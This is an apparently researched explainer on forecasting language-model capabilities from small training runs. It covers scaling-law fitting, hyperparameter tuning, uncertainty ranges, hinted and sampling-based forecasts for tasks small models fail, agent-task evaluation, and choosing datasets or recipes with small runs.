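Fitting a curve means finding the constants that minimize its overall error. A computer program usually starts from a guess and adjusts the constants until no small change improves the fit. It can stop at a poor solution if every nearby alternative is worse, so some researchers repeat the search from many starting points. To reproduce the Chinchilla method, Li and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points.

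The fitted constants can depend on where the search starts. With the data recovered from the Chinchilla paper, a search that started from the published constants barely moved, but a search from the whole grid of starting points found different constants that fit better. Someone who checks a published law by starting from its own constants may therefore seem to confirm it without having tested much.

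Li and colleagues found that removing all models above about 100 million parameters greatly changed the best token-to-parameter ratio implied by the law. Using one learning rate for all model sizes, instead of the best one for each, also gave very different laws. The method of penalizing errors in the fit had a somewhat smaller effect. Squaring every error lets one failed run pull the whole curve toward it, so many researchers use the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size.

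Prediction error also depends on the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) tested several scaling laws for loss on 112 runs that used more compute than any run in the fit. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's.

Many researchers take logarithms to turn a power law into a straight line, which is easy to fit. Li and colleagues generally advise against this because it changes how much each error counts. The direct law needs two logarithms to become a line. After that transformation, a one-point error in accuracy shifts the score more than four times as much at an accuracy of 2% as at 50%, and about seven times as much at 95% as at 50%. A forecaster can avoid this distortion by fitting the curve to accuracy itself or by weighting each point according to its sampling error.

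Readers often can't tell which choices a team made. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 fitted a law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and 19 provided code for the analysis. Most did not report any meaningful check of the law. The survey mostly covers loss laws. Downstream forecasts need more explanation because they involve further choices, such as the cutoff above chance, the smoothing, and which checkpoints to discard.

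### Tuning the small models

No fitting method can produce an accurate scaling law from a series of badly tuned models. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of hyperparameters at each size to get an accurate loss law from very small models. They chose the combinations at random, kept the best runs, and checked the law on models with up to 268 million parameters. With 16 combinations they found no usable law, and with 64 the law was visible but imprecise. Reducing the learning rate during each run cut the squared error on the largest models by 98%, while the way they counted parameters made little difference.

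Small models need the most tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of coming that close with the smaller model and 73% with the larger one. Poor tuning adds noise and can also bias the forecast. If the smallest models are usually the worst tuned, performance will appear to improve faster with model size than it really does, and the forecast for the large model will tend to be too optimistic.

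Small models take the least compute to tune. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Trying 256 hyperparameter combinations at 34 million parameters therefore takes a quarter of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

Even with good tuning, long extrapolations were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out because each sample gave a different irreducible loss. Far enough out, the forecast depends almost entirely on the irreducible loss, which is hard to estimate from models that are still improving quickly. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses simulated runs to illustrate that even when the irreducible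 loss is known, uncertainty about the exponent makes the forecast less certain with every further multiple of compute.

Some long-range loss forecasts have been accurate. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) used 136 combinations of model size and compute, trying several learning rates and seeds for each and keeping the best run. Its fitted law predicted the loss of five later models to within 1%, at up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. Marin's forecast, at 300 times the compute, was also very close. These teams fitted runs across a wide range of compute, which may be why their curves predicted loss more accurately than those fitted to the four tiny model sizes.

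For a limited budget, Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely separated sizes over many similar ones. Errors at the smallest and largest sizes affect the slope most. The smallest size should get by far the most runs, since each takes so little compute. This is sensible advice for a loss curve whose form the developer already trusts. A downstream forecast also needs some models in the middle, because two or three sizes are too few to show whether the scores bend.

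### Learning the curve from other people's models

A forecaster can train a neural network on the histories of earlier models instead of choosing a formula. NeuNeu, the network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, was trained on 9,504 accuracy curves, covering 66 tasks in each of 144 public training runs. The runs combined six model sizes (90 million to 1 billion parameters) with 24 datasets. NeuNeu predicts a range of likely accuracies later in a model's training run from its accuracy so far, the amount of compute between measurements, and the probabilities the model gives to the words of a sample text.

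NeuNeu's average error was a little over half that of an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from loss. The difference was especially large on HellaSwag, where NeuNeu's error was 0.5 points and the curve's was 4.0. Some of the test models, such as Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, were very different from those in the training set. The network also worked on 13 tasks that the researchers had left out of its training, which isn't possible with a separate curve for each task.

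Each method had an advantage in this comparison. The researchers gave the S-shaped curve the model's true future loss, so its error would be larger in real use. They gave only NeuNeu the target model's accuracy during the first 20% of its training. About nine-tenths of the improvement remained when they removed the word probabilities from the network's input, so most of the gain came from the accuracy history and the more flexible method. Curves with a break again gave mixed results, doing better than the S-shaped curve on four of ten well-known benchmarks and worse on the other six.

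NeuNeu needs data from the first 20% of a run, so a developer can use it to decide whether to continue a run that looks disappointing, but not whether to start one. Its average error covers all the later checkpoints, including those soon after the 20% mark, which are presumably easier to predict than the final score. The tests were all classification tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work for writing code or solving math problems.

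Unlike most published forecasts, NeuNeu's include an uncertainty range that has been tested. Its 80% range contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time, so the stated uncertainty was about right. Krajewski and colleagues give average errors but no ranges, and list this as a limitation of their work.

### Turning a curve into a range

A developer can get a range from an ordinary curve by resampling. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) does this by drawing 1,500 artificial datasets from the real runs. Each dataset is drawn at random, and the same run can be picked more than once while others are left out. Refitting the law to every dataset shows how much the constants depend on which runs happened to be in the ladder. For a forecast, the developer would also calculate the target's score from each refit and use the middle 90% of those scores as the range.

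*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) refits its law 100 times, each time to a random 90% of the observations, and interprets the narrow ranges as a sign of stability. But the samples share most of their data, so they can't differ by much. For a simple average, this procedure gives a range only about a third as wide as ordinary resampling does. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) instead keeps the curve fixed and resamples only the held-out results. It notes that its ranges leave out the uncertainty from fitting the law and from random seeds.

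A curve can predict losses accurately inside the ladder and still leave a wide range of predictions outside it. *M3* (2026), a paper on a model of financial markets, left out each of its five model sizes in turn and predicted the missing losses to within 0.66% on average. Yet when the researchers resampled the curve's residuals, the 90% range for one exponent was 0.28 to 0.49. With an exponent of 0.28, a tenfold increase in the corresponding input removes about 48% of that input's share of the reducible loss. With 0.49, it removes about 67%. The paper adds that even this range leaves out the variation between repeated runs, because there was only one run for each combination.

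For a downstream forecast, the developer can combine these methods as follows:

1. Before training the largest small model, write down the curve, the cutoff above chance, and how large a miss would count as failure. This prevents the developer from choosing whichever curve happens to look best afterwards.
2. Fit the curve without the largest small model and forecast its score. If that model has three times the compute of the next one and the target has 30 times as much again, a success shows little about the real forecast. A ladder with enough models allows a harder test, in which the developer leaves out the top two or three and forecasts the largest from the rest.
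3. Put the held-out models back and fit again. They are the closest to the target, and leaving them out can be costly, as Gadre and colleagues found when they dropped their 1.4-billion-parameter run.
4. Resample and refit about 1,000 times. All the checkpoints from one run should stay together, because they share a seed and settings and so aren't independent evidence. If the ladder has only a handful of runs, random draws will often miss one end of it. It is then better to keep every run's compute fixed and shuffle the misses around the curve, as in *M3*. Two or three extra seeds at the larger sizes will show how much the scores vary from run to run.
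5. Repeat the forecast with another plausible curve, such as a two-stage forecast or a curve with a break, and widen the range to include its answer. Resampling takes the formula for granted, so it can't reveal that the formula is wrong.
6. Report the range with its probability, and check it across tasks. If the developer gives 80% ranges for the held-out model on 20 tasks, about 16 of the scores should fall inside. If only ten do, the ranges for the target need to be much wider.

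## Forecasting tasks that small models fail

When small models all score near zero on a task, forecasters have no trend to extend. These tasks are often the ones that developers and safety teams most want to forecast, such as olympiad math, long programming projects or breaking into computer networks.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* uses Delphi, the ladder behind Marin's accurate loss forecast, to show how badly an ordinary curve can forecast such tasks. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, Delphi consists of a recipe for choosing a model at each compute budget, the models trained that way with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs, and a loss law fitted to the smaller models. The largest model answers 25.9% of GSM8K's school math problems correctly, but every model trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs scores between 0.5% and 2%.

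The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve of accuracy against compute to the small models. When they used only the three smallest, trained with up to about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOPs, the forecast for the largest model was too high. When they used all the models up to 10^20 FLOPs, it was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOPs still left it 12 points too low. The caption of the paper's opening figure reports the overshoot and the abstract reports the shortfall because they describe different fits. With scores this close to zero, noise can push the forecast either way.

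### Giving small models part of the solution

The remedy in *Hinted Scaling Laws* is to help the small models until they score above zero, measure how accuracy depends on both help and compute, and work out what a larger model would score without help. The researchers tried three kinds of help, each with an adjustable hint level, H:

- Truncation: the evaluator puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. H is the share of the solution shown.
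- Masking: the evaluator shows the whole solution but hides some of its words at random. H is the share of words left visible.
- Logit mixing: a stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose every token. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The evaluator adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test before converting them.

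At H = 0, all three give the original benchmark. For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions so that models couldn't just copy it. They then fitted one formula to all the small models at all hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(p × S + q × H + r))

S is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A and B are the upper and lower limits of the curve, and F is a floor, the small score that models get before they can do the task. The constants p and q set how strongly compute and hints affect the score, and r shifts the curve. To forecast a larger model's score, the researchers put in its compute and set H to zero.

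The important assumption is that compute and hints add together inside the S-shaped curve. A given increase in the hint level then has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed number, whatever the size of the model. If the floor is negligible and the curve runs from 0 to 1, each step up in compute or hint level multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. Here is an example with invented numbers:

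| Compute (FLOPs) | Hint level | Odds of a correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.5 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 10^20 | 0.5 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 10^20 | 0.6 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 10^20 | 0 (implied) | 1 to 128 | 0.8% |
| 10^23 | 0 (forecast) | 1 to 2 | 33% |

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, and increasing the hint by 0.1 doubles them. Removing a hint of 0.5 therefore divides the odds by 32, which makes the accuracy of the model at 10^20 FLOPs too low to measure well. Increasing compute to 10^23 FLOPs multiplies the odds by 64, which gives a forecast accuracy of 33% without the hint.

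A hint is useful for forecasting only if the better model can do more with it. If the evaluator gives the model the right answer with probability H, accuracy rises smoothly with H, but two models that score zero without help get identical scores at every value of H, even if one is much closer to solving the problems.

### How well the forecasts did

The best result on Delphi came from logit mixing. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with the worked solution in its prompt. The researchers used models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs to forecast the accuracy of the 10^23-FLOP model to within 3 points. Across nine different selections of small models, the forecasts missed by 3.3 points on average and 6.6 at worst. These errors are small for an extrapolation by a factor of 1,000 or more, but getting them that low took three training runs with different random seeds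 at each of the smaller budgets. With one seed per budget, as in most ladders, the average miss was 10.2 points.

Truncation and masking don't need a teacher, but they helped the weakest models less. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12% even when given the whole solution except the answer. For targets with more than ten times the compute of the fitted models, forecasts from masking were much too low and those from truncation much too high, but the average of the two did well. It's hard to know whether the errors would cancel as well on another model ladder.

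The researchers also tested this average on four families of released models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3), forecasting each family's largest member from its smaller ones. They used AIME, a high-school math competition, and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions. Across these families and Delphi, the median error fell from 21 points with the ordinary curve to 4.3 with hints. In the most extreme case, the ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models gave a forecast of nearly 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

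The ordinary curve is a weak baseline, though. Four of the five targets in the main comparison scored about 26%, 23%, 12% and 11%, so a forecast of zero would have missed them by only that many percentage points. Hinting still looks clearly better than forecasting zero. On Delphi, it also beat a two-stage forecast, which predicted the loss on worked solutions and then accuracy from that loss. The second stage was fitted only to small models, whose accuracies were near zero, and the forecast missed by 16 to 24 points.

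### Where hinting falls short

Hinting beat the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 19 independent comparisons would give, because they reuse the same few targets with different numbers of small models in the fit. The researchers also chose the formula after seeing results for whole families, including the largest models, so these were not advance forecasts like Marin's registered prediction.

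The main results exclude cases where every model in the family scored above zero without hints, and cases where none did. Excluding the first kind is reasonable, since an ordinary curve can be fitted to those scores. Excluding the second kind matters more, because those cases can reveal false alarms, where a forecaster predicts a jump but the largest model still fails. Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models, for example, score between about 2% and 4% on HLE at every size, and the paper reports their forecasts in an appendix. A safety team would want to know how often the method gives false alarms as well as how often it catches a real jump.

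This kind of forecast also requires worked solutions to the problems. GSM8K comes with them, but for AIME and HLE the researchers had to generate them with frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they kept only the HLE questions that those models solved. A developer forecasting something that no existing model can do would need people to write the solutions. Logit mixing requires a teacher model that is stronger than the small models and uses the same tokenizer.

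The choice of teacher can cause problems. Most of the released families had no suitable outside teacher, so the researchers used each family's second-largest model. On AIME, some small Qwen2.5 models then scored higher than larger ones at intermediate hint levels, but the method requires larger models to score higher. The smaller models made less confident predictions, so the teacher's logits influenced them more. Rescaling those logits mostly corrected the order and reduced the forecast error for the largest Qwen2.5 model from 6.4 points to 4.8, but the researchers devised this correction after seeing the problem.

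### Sampling until something works

An earlier approach was to measure success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and one that solves it once in a million will both almost certainly score zero on a single attempt. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, told such models apart by sampling answers to each problem until one or two were correct, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They estimated the success rate by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of attempts.

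They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. Their formula has the same shape as Krajewski and colleagues' direct law, with parameters in place of compute:

−log(success rate) = c / N^a

They fitted it to each benchmark's average success rate and, separately, to each question. For questions that the small models almost never solved, the per-question fit used the loss on the correct answer to make up for the lack of successes.

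| Test | Training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | code and general text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | code and general text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | code and general text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper emphasizes the top row, where the question-by-question forecast missed by 0.05% of the true value. On Emoji Movie, where the model has to name a film from a few emojis, the same method missed by 19%, more than twice the error of the simpler fit. The target model was also close in size to the models used in the fit. It had 1.6 times the parameters of the next largest model and about 2.6 times the compute, because the number of training tokens grew in proportion.

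This method assumes that a lucky guess is practically impossible, so it doesn't suit multiple-choice tests. It also assumes that improvement follows the formula at every model size. On five of eight BIG-bench tasks about unusual patterns, progress sped up as the models grew, and the formula's forecast would have been too low. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit.

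Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested longer extrapolations on the Pythia models. They forecast the chance that at least one of k attempts at a GSM8K problem would succeed. For k up to 100, their compute-based forecasts became reliable only once the fit included a model with about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed a model with about a thirtieth of the target's compute. Sampling more answers made rare successes detectable, but the forecasts still needed models fairly close to the target.

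### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that training a model directly on examples of a task makes the jump in accuracy appear earlier, in weaker models. With more examples, it appears earlier still. They described this with two formulas:

accuracy = B + A × max(E(D) − L, 0)

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + c

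Accuracy stays flat until the model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold, then rises in a straight line as the loss falls further. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples. The forecaster fine-tunes small models on different amounts of data, fits the constants in this relationship, and then reduces the number of examples to the handful in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning. The straight line was chosen to locate the jump, so it doesn't reliably forecast the score beyond that point.

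They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the result on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could still succeed. The largest gap between the compute of the best fitted checkpoint and that of the first model past the jump was:

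- 4.3 times on MMLU;
- 3.9 times on GSM8K;
- 2.3 times on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical;
- 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

Even these distances may be overstated, because a forecast that missed by 0.1 still counted as a success. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, quadrupling compute from 10^22 FLOPs at 20 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by about 0.07. The comparison is rough because the formula comes from different models and text, but a forecast could apparently pass even if its error, converted to compute, was larger than the distance it covered.

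Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved just 0.16% of problems. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because the series had no larger model.

### Long agent tasks

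None of these tests involved an agent, a model that works through a long task by using tools and reacting to the results. Sampling quickly becomes unaffordable for agents. *Hinted Scaling Laws* estimates that one attempt at a simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, but it might succeed less than once in 100,000 attempts. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may also work less well for agents, because agents have to combine many skills.

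Hints carry over to agents more easily, since an evaluator can replay part of a successful attempt and let another model continue. *Hinted Scaling Laws* proposes this but doesn't test it. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, came closest to testing it, using ten base models (models before post-training). They took successful runs by stronger coding agents and found the decisive step, the first change after which the software passed its tests. Each base model saw everything up to that step and had 16 tries at making the change itself. With runs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the base models' ranking had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the ranking of their post-trained versions on the same benchmark. With runs from a different benchmark, the correlation was 0.95. Scores on the short HumanEval exercises had a correlation of −0.39.

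That is good evidence that a partly completed task can reveal differences between models that would all fail the whole task. But Yu and colleagues ranked the models and did not forecast their scores. They also always gave the models nearly all of the work leading up to the solution. Because they didn't vary the amount, there is no trend to extend back to zero help. A model that can make the last change might still be unable to find the right file, run the tests or recover from its own earlier mistakes.

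Estimating an agent's success on a whole task from its success on the parts has had mixed results. In the milestone method, an evaluator divides the task into stages, starts the agent at each stage with the earlier ones already complete, and multiplies the success rates. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with 100 full attempts at each of ten tasks. The estimates were accurate when agents had to pass every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were consistently too low because agents found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. With this scoring, the true success rate lay outside the 97.5% interval for seven tasks.

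Højmark and colleagues found even larger underestimates when an expert chose among the agent's possible next steps and the evaluator reduced the estimated success rate for each choice. This method halves the estimate at every step, even if the expert always picks the agent's most likely option. After ten steps, an agent that needed no help would appear to have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success.

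Milestones can also make failure look more certain than it is. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a four-stage task on which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at every stage. The original evaluators put the chance of completing the whole task below one in 2,700. Yet ten failures at one stage are compatible with a success rate of up to about 28%, and if all four rates were that high, the chance would be about one in 150. The original estimate assumes that the uncertainty at each stage is independent. The paper adds that the prepared starting points may differ from the situations an agent would reach on its own, which is also a problem for agent hints.

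An agent may also score zero on a long task only because it ran out of tokens. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model it tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens per attempt. A developer should therefore rerun some of the failed attempts with a much larger budget before using hints or any other method to forecast when models will start to succeed.

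## Choosing between training recipes with small runs

Developers often need to know only which of two datasets, architectures or optimizers will produce the better large model, not what score that model will get. They usually train a small model with each recipe and choose the recipe that scores better. This works as long as the recipes' order stays the same as the models grow, so it fails if their curves cross between the small size and the large one.

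### How a crossing misleads

In this invented example, a developer has to choose between two datasets for a run of 10^22 FLOPs. Small models do better with dataset A, but each tenfold increase in compute removes only 10% of errors with A, compared with 15% with B.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 40.0% | 36.0% | 4.0 |
| 10^20 | 46.0% | 45.6% | 0.4 |
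| 10^21 | 51.4% | 53.8% | −2.4 |
| 10^22 | 56.3% | 60.7% | −4.4 |

A developer who tests only at 10^19 FLOPs will pick A and lose 4.4 points. Testing at 10^20 as well would show A's lead almost disappearing, and the developer could then guess that B will overtake it.

But extrapolation also magnifies noise. Suppose each measured score is typically off by one point. One dataset's measured lead over another at a single size is then typically off by about 1.4 points. Extending the lead in a straight line from 10^19 and 10^20 to 10^22 means tripling the later lead and subtracting twice the earlier one, which raises the typical error to about 5.1 points. If one dataset were really three points better at every size, comparing them at one size would pick the wrong one about 2% of the time, and extrapolating would do so about 28% of the time. Which method is better depends on how noisy the scores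 are and how often real curves cross.

### DataDecide

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on real models, some of which Lourie, Hu and Cho later reused. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora, with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. The corpora include well-known collections such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb, and variants with different filters, mixtures or rules for removing duplicates.

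The researchers treated the billion-parameter models' results as the correct answers. For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, they checked whether the small models' results favored the same corpus, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They call the share of matching pairs "decision accuracy." Random guessing would score 50%.

Ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models got about 80% of the pairs right, using about 2% of the target's compute. The researchers tried eight ways of extrapolating a scaling law for each corpus, including two-stage and direct forecasts. None led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. Noise probably explains this, as in the example above. The simple ranking's high accuracy suggests that few crossings between the corpora's trends mattered, though the researchers saw trends cross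 often and found it hard to tell true crossings from noise.

The target model had only about seven times as many parameters as the 150-million-parameter models. When the gap in scale is much larger, the recipes' performance curves are more likely to cross, and a ranking at one size can't show whether they will. DataDecide is therefore good evidence that simple rankings work across small gaps in scale, but weak evidence that they work for a run with thousands of times more compute.

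It is also hard to say how much the wrong 20% of choices would hurt performance. If errors were equally likely for every pair, the best corpus would lose about five of its 24 comparisons and rank sixth. Most errors probably involve corpora with similar scores, where a wrong choice makes little difference, but decision accuracy counts every pair equally. Some of the differences are within the noise even at the target size, where the standard deviation between seeds could be as high as two points on most tasks.

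How well small models ranked corpora varied greatly by benchmark. They could rank corpora for ARC-Easy with 100,000 times less compute than the target models. For BoolQ, the rankings were hardly better than guessing until they were based on partly trained versions of the target models.

In the smallest runs, ranking corpora by the probability of the right answer, or by the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, worked at least as well as ranking them by accuracy. These probability measures gave decision accuracy above 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, using just 0.01% of the target's compute. Ranking by accuracy had been almost useless on the programming tests. On two math tests, decisions stayed close to guessing with either kind of measure.

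Adding in the wrong answers does no harm, even though they make accuracy hard to forecast. The researchers suggest that the total probability of all the answers shows how much a model has learned about the subject of the test, which helps to rank corpora when the models are too weak to choose between the answers. Closer to the target model's size, accuracy and the measures that penalize wrong answers became more useful for ranking.

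### Signal and noise in benchmarks

*Signal and Noise*, which uses many of the same models, offers a way to tell in advance which benchmarks will rank recipes reliably. It defines two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over the last few checkpoints / average score

A benchmark's signal is the spread in scores among models trained on different corpora with similar compute. Its noise is how much one model's score varies near the end of training. A ten-point spread is useful if scores vary by half a point, but not if they vary by five. The ratio of signal to noise tracked decision accuracy across benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither quantity did on its own.

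A developer can calculate the ratio from small runs that already exist. But the signal depends only on the best and worst models, so one very poor corpus can make a benchmark look good at separating the others.

The researchers tested three ways to improve the ratio. One was to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Keeping the best 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, even though it left far fewer questions. They suspected that noisy subjects have more faulty questions, and found that 10 of the 20 subjects with the most known errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But about seven would overlap by chance, so this is weak evidence.

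Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%, but required a few more evaluations.

Replacing the usual score with bits per byte on the correct answer gave the largest gains. The table shows decision accuracy for predicting the ranking at 1 billion parameters from models with 150 million.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
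|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 74% | 95% |
| Social IQa | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA | 73% | 73% |
| HumanEval | 74% | 96% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH | 51% | 90% |

These gains come partly from how decision accuracy is defined. The formula uses the same measure for the small and large models, so the right-hand column shows how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. That probably explains the apparent conflict with DataDecide over math. DataDecide also reports decision accuracy above 80% on math tests when it judges the large models by the probability of the right answer, but not when it judges them by accuracy. A developer who wants a model that solves math problems still has to show that the smoother measure leads to the right choice of data.

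### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow someone else's solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel and three co-authors compare models by giving them a problem with an expert's worked solution and recording their predictions for each token of the solution. The measures include whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely guesses, how highly the model ranks that token, and how uncertain the model is. The researchers average each measure over the last 1,000 tokens of the solution, in some cases giving more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model is unsure. Ten measures and eight weightings give 80 proxy metrics. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

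On DataDecide's 25 corpora, the best of the 80 measures was the top-five measure with extra weight on common tokens. It ranked more than 85% of pairs of corpora correctly using models with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Ranking by the small models' benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth of the target's compute to do as well, about 10,000 times as much.

That factor probably overstates the practical benefit. It comes from a comparison with accuracy, a poor measure for tiny models, and DataDecide's own probability measures already worked on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the target model's compute. The researchers also picked the best metric after seeing the results, and a different one was best in their other experiments. A developer without large models to check against wouldn't know which of the 80 metrics to trust.

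The researchers then ranked 18 finished reasoning models, with 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in math, science, programming and professional knowledge. They trained a simple ranking program on the 80 metrics and the models' scores on four of the benchmarks, then tested it on the other two. They repeated this for every possible split. The program's rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.54 for the best single metric chosen in the same way.

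Loss on web text is a weak baseline here, because post-training changes how models predict ordinary text and the models come from six families. The ranking program also had the advantage of learning from real benchmark scores. The main comparison omits an obvious baseline, ranking the models by their average score on the four known benchmarks.

In a third experiment, the researchers forecast the final scores of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from checkpoints in the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps, an 18-fold range of compute. Across ten easier benchmarks, forecasts from a proxy metric were off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. On HellaSwag, the proxy forecast was off by 0.3 points and the loss forecast by 9.4. But the proxy was the most accurate predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on OpenBookQA its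 forecast was off by 6.9 points while the forecast from compute was almost exact. All the checkpoints came from one run, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can predict the score of a larger model.

### Rankings that reverse

Even at one model size, which dataset does better can depend on the training hyperparameters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a web corpus with a more heavily deduplicated version, and a slightly higher learning rate reversed their ranking. Researchers often use the same hyperparameters for every corpus to be fair, but the team that trains the large model will tune them for the chosen data.

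Tuning every small model separately is one solution, but the researchers suggest using less compute by training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. Across 23 data recipes, ranked by loss on a single validation corpus, the Pile, this raised the rank correlation between a small model's results and those of tuned billion-parameter models to above 0.95. Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities, so the result doesn't establish that the method picks the best data for a particular task.

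Scale can also reverse a ranking of recipes, especially when good data are scarce. A strict filter leaves better text but less of it, so a long training run has to repeat it many times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes this in models trained on images and captions. A popular filter that kept about 10% of the data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the same with text. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The strictest filter kept 2.1%. The raw text gave the worst loss with little compute, but eventually gave the best for models with at least 330 million parameters. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of this reversal against most of the filters, even after 100 billion training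 tokens.

This result isn't a good reason for a developer with plenty of fresh text to stop filtering. The researchers estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, raw text may become the best choice at about 10^30 FLOPs, or about 26,000 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, but they extrapolate a very long way, from pools of at most 10 billion tokens. The experiment is more useful as a warning about testing filters on small models when the large run will have to repeat its data.

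The best number of repetitions can also change with model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of specialized text with a larger supply of general text. On a collection of mathematical writing, 16 passes over the specialized text beat eight for a model with 50 million parameters, but eight passes won at 80 million. At 520 million, eight passes won all twelve paired comparisons, by about 0.5 in loss. A developer who chose 16 passes based on the smallest model would have trained the largest on twice as many tokens and got a worse result.

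### Improvements that grow or shrink with scale

Architectures and optimizers can also have different effects at different scales. Researchers often describe an improvement by its compute multiplier, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a certain loss divided by the compute the new one needs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one test is enough to find the multiplier if it is the same at every scale. Developers don't know beforehand whether it will change with scale, and if it does, they have to test at several scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that some changes may do harm at small scale before they start to help.

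In September 2026, Chen and colleagues presented an architecture whose multiplier over a standard transformer grew with compute. Partway through training, it copies its middle layers to make the network deeper. It also rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of the early ones. The multiplier was 1.30 at 10^18 FLOPs and 1.55 at 10^20, so a test at the smaller budget would have understated the gain at the larger one.

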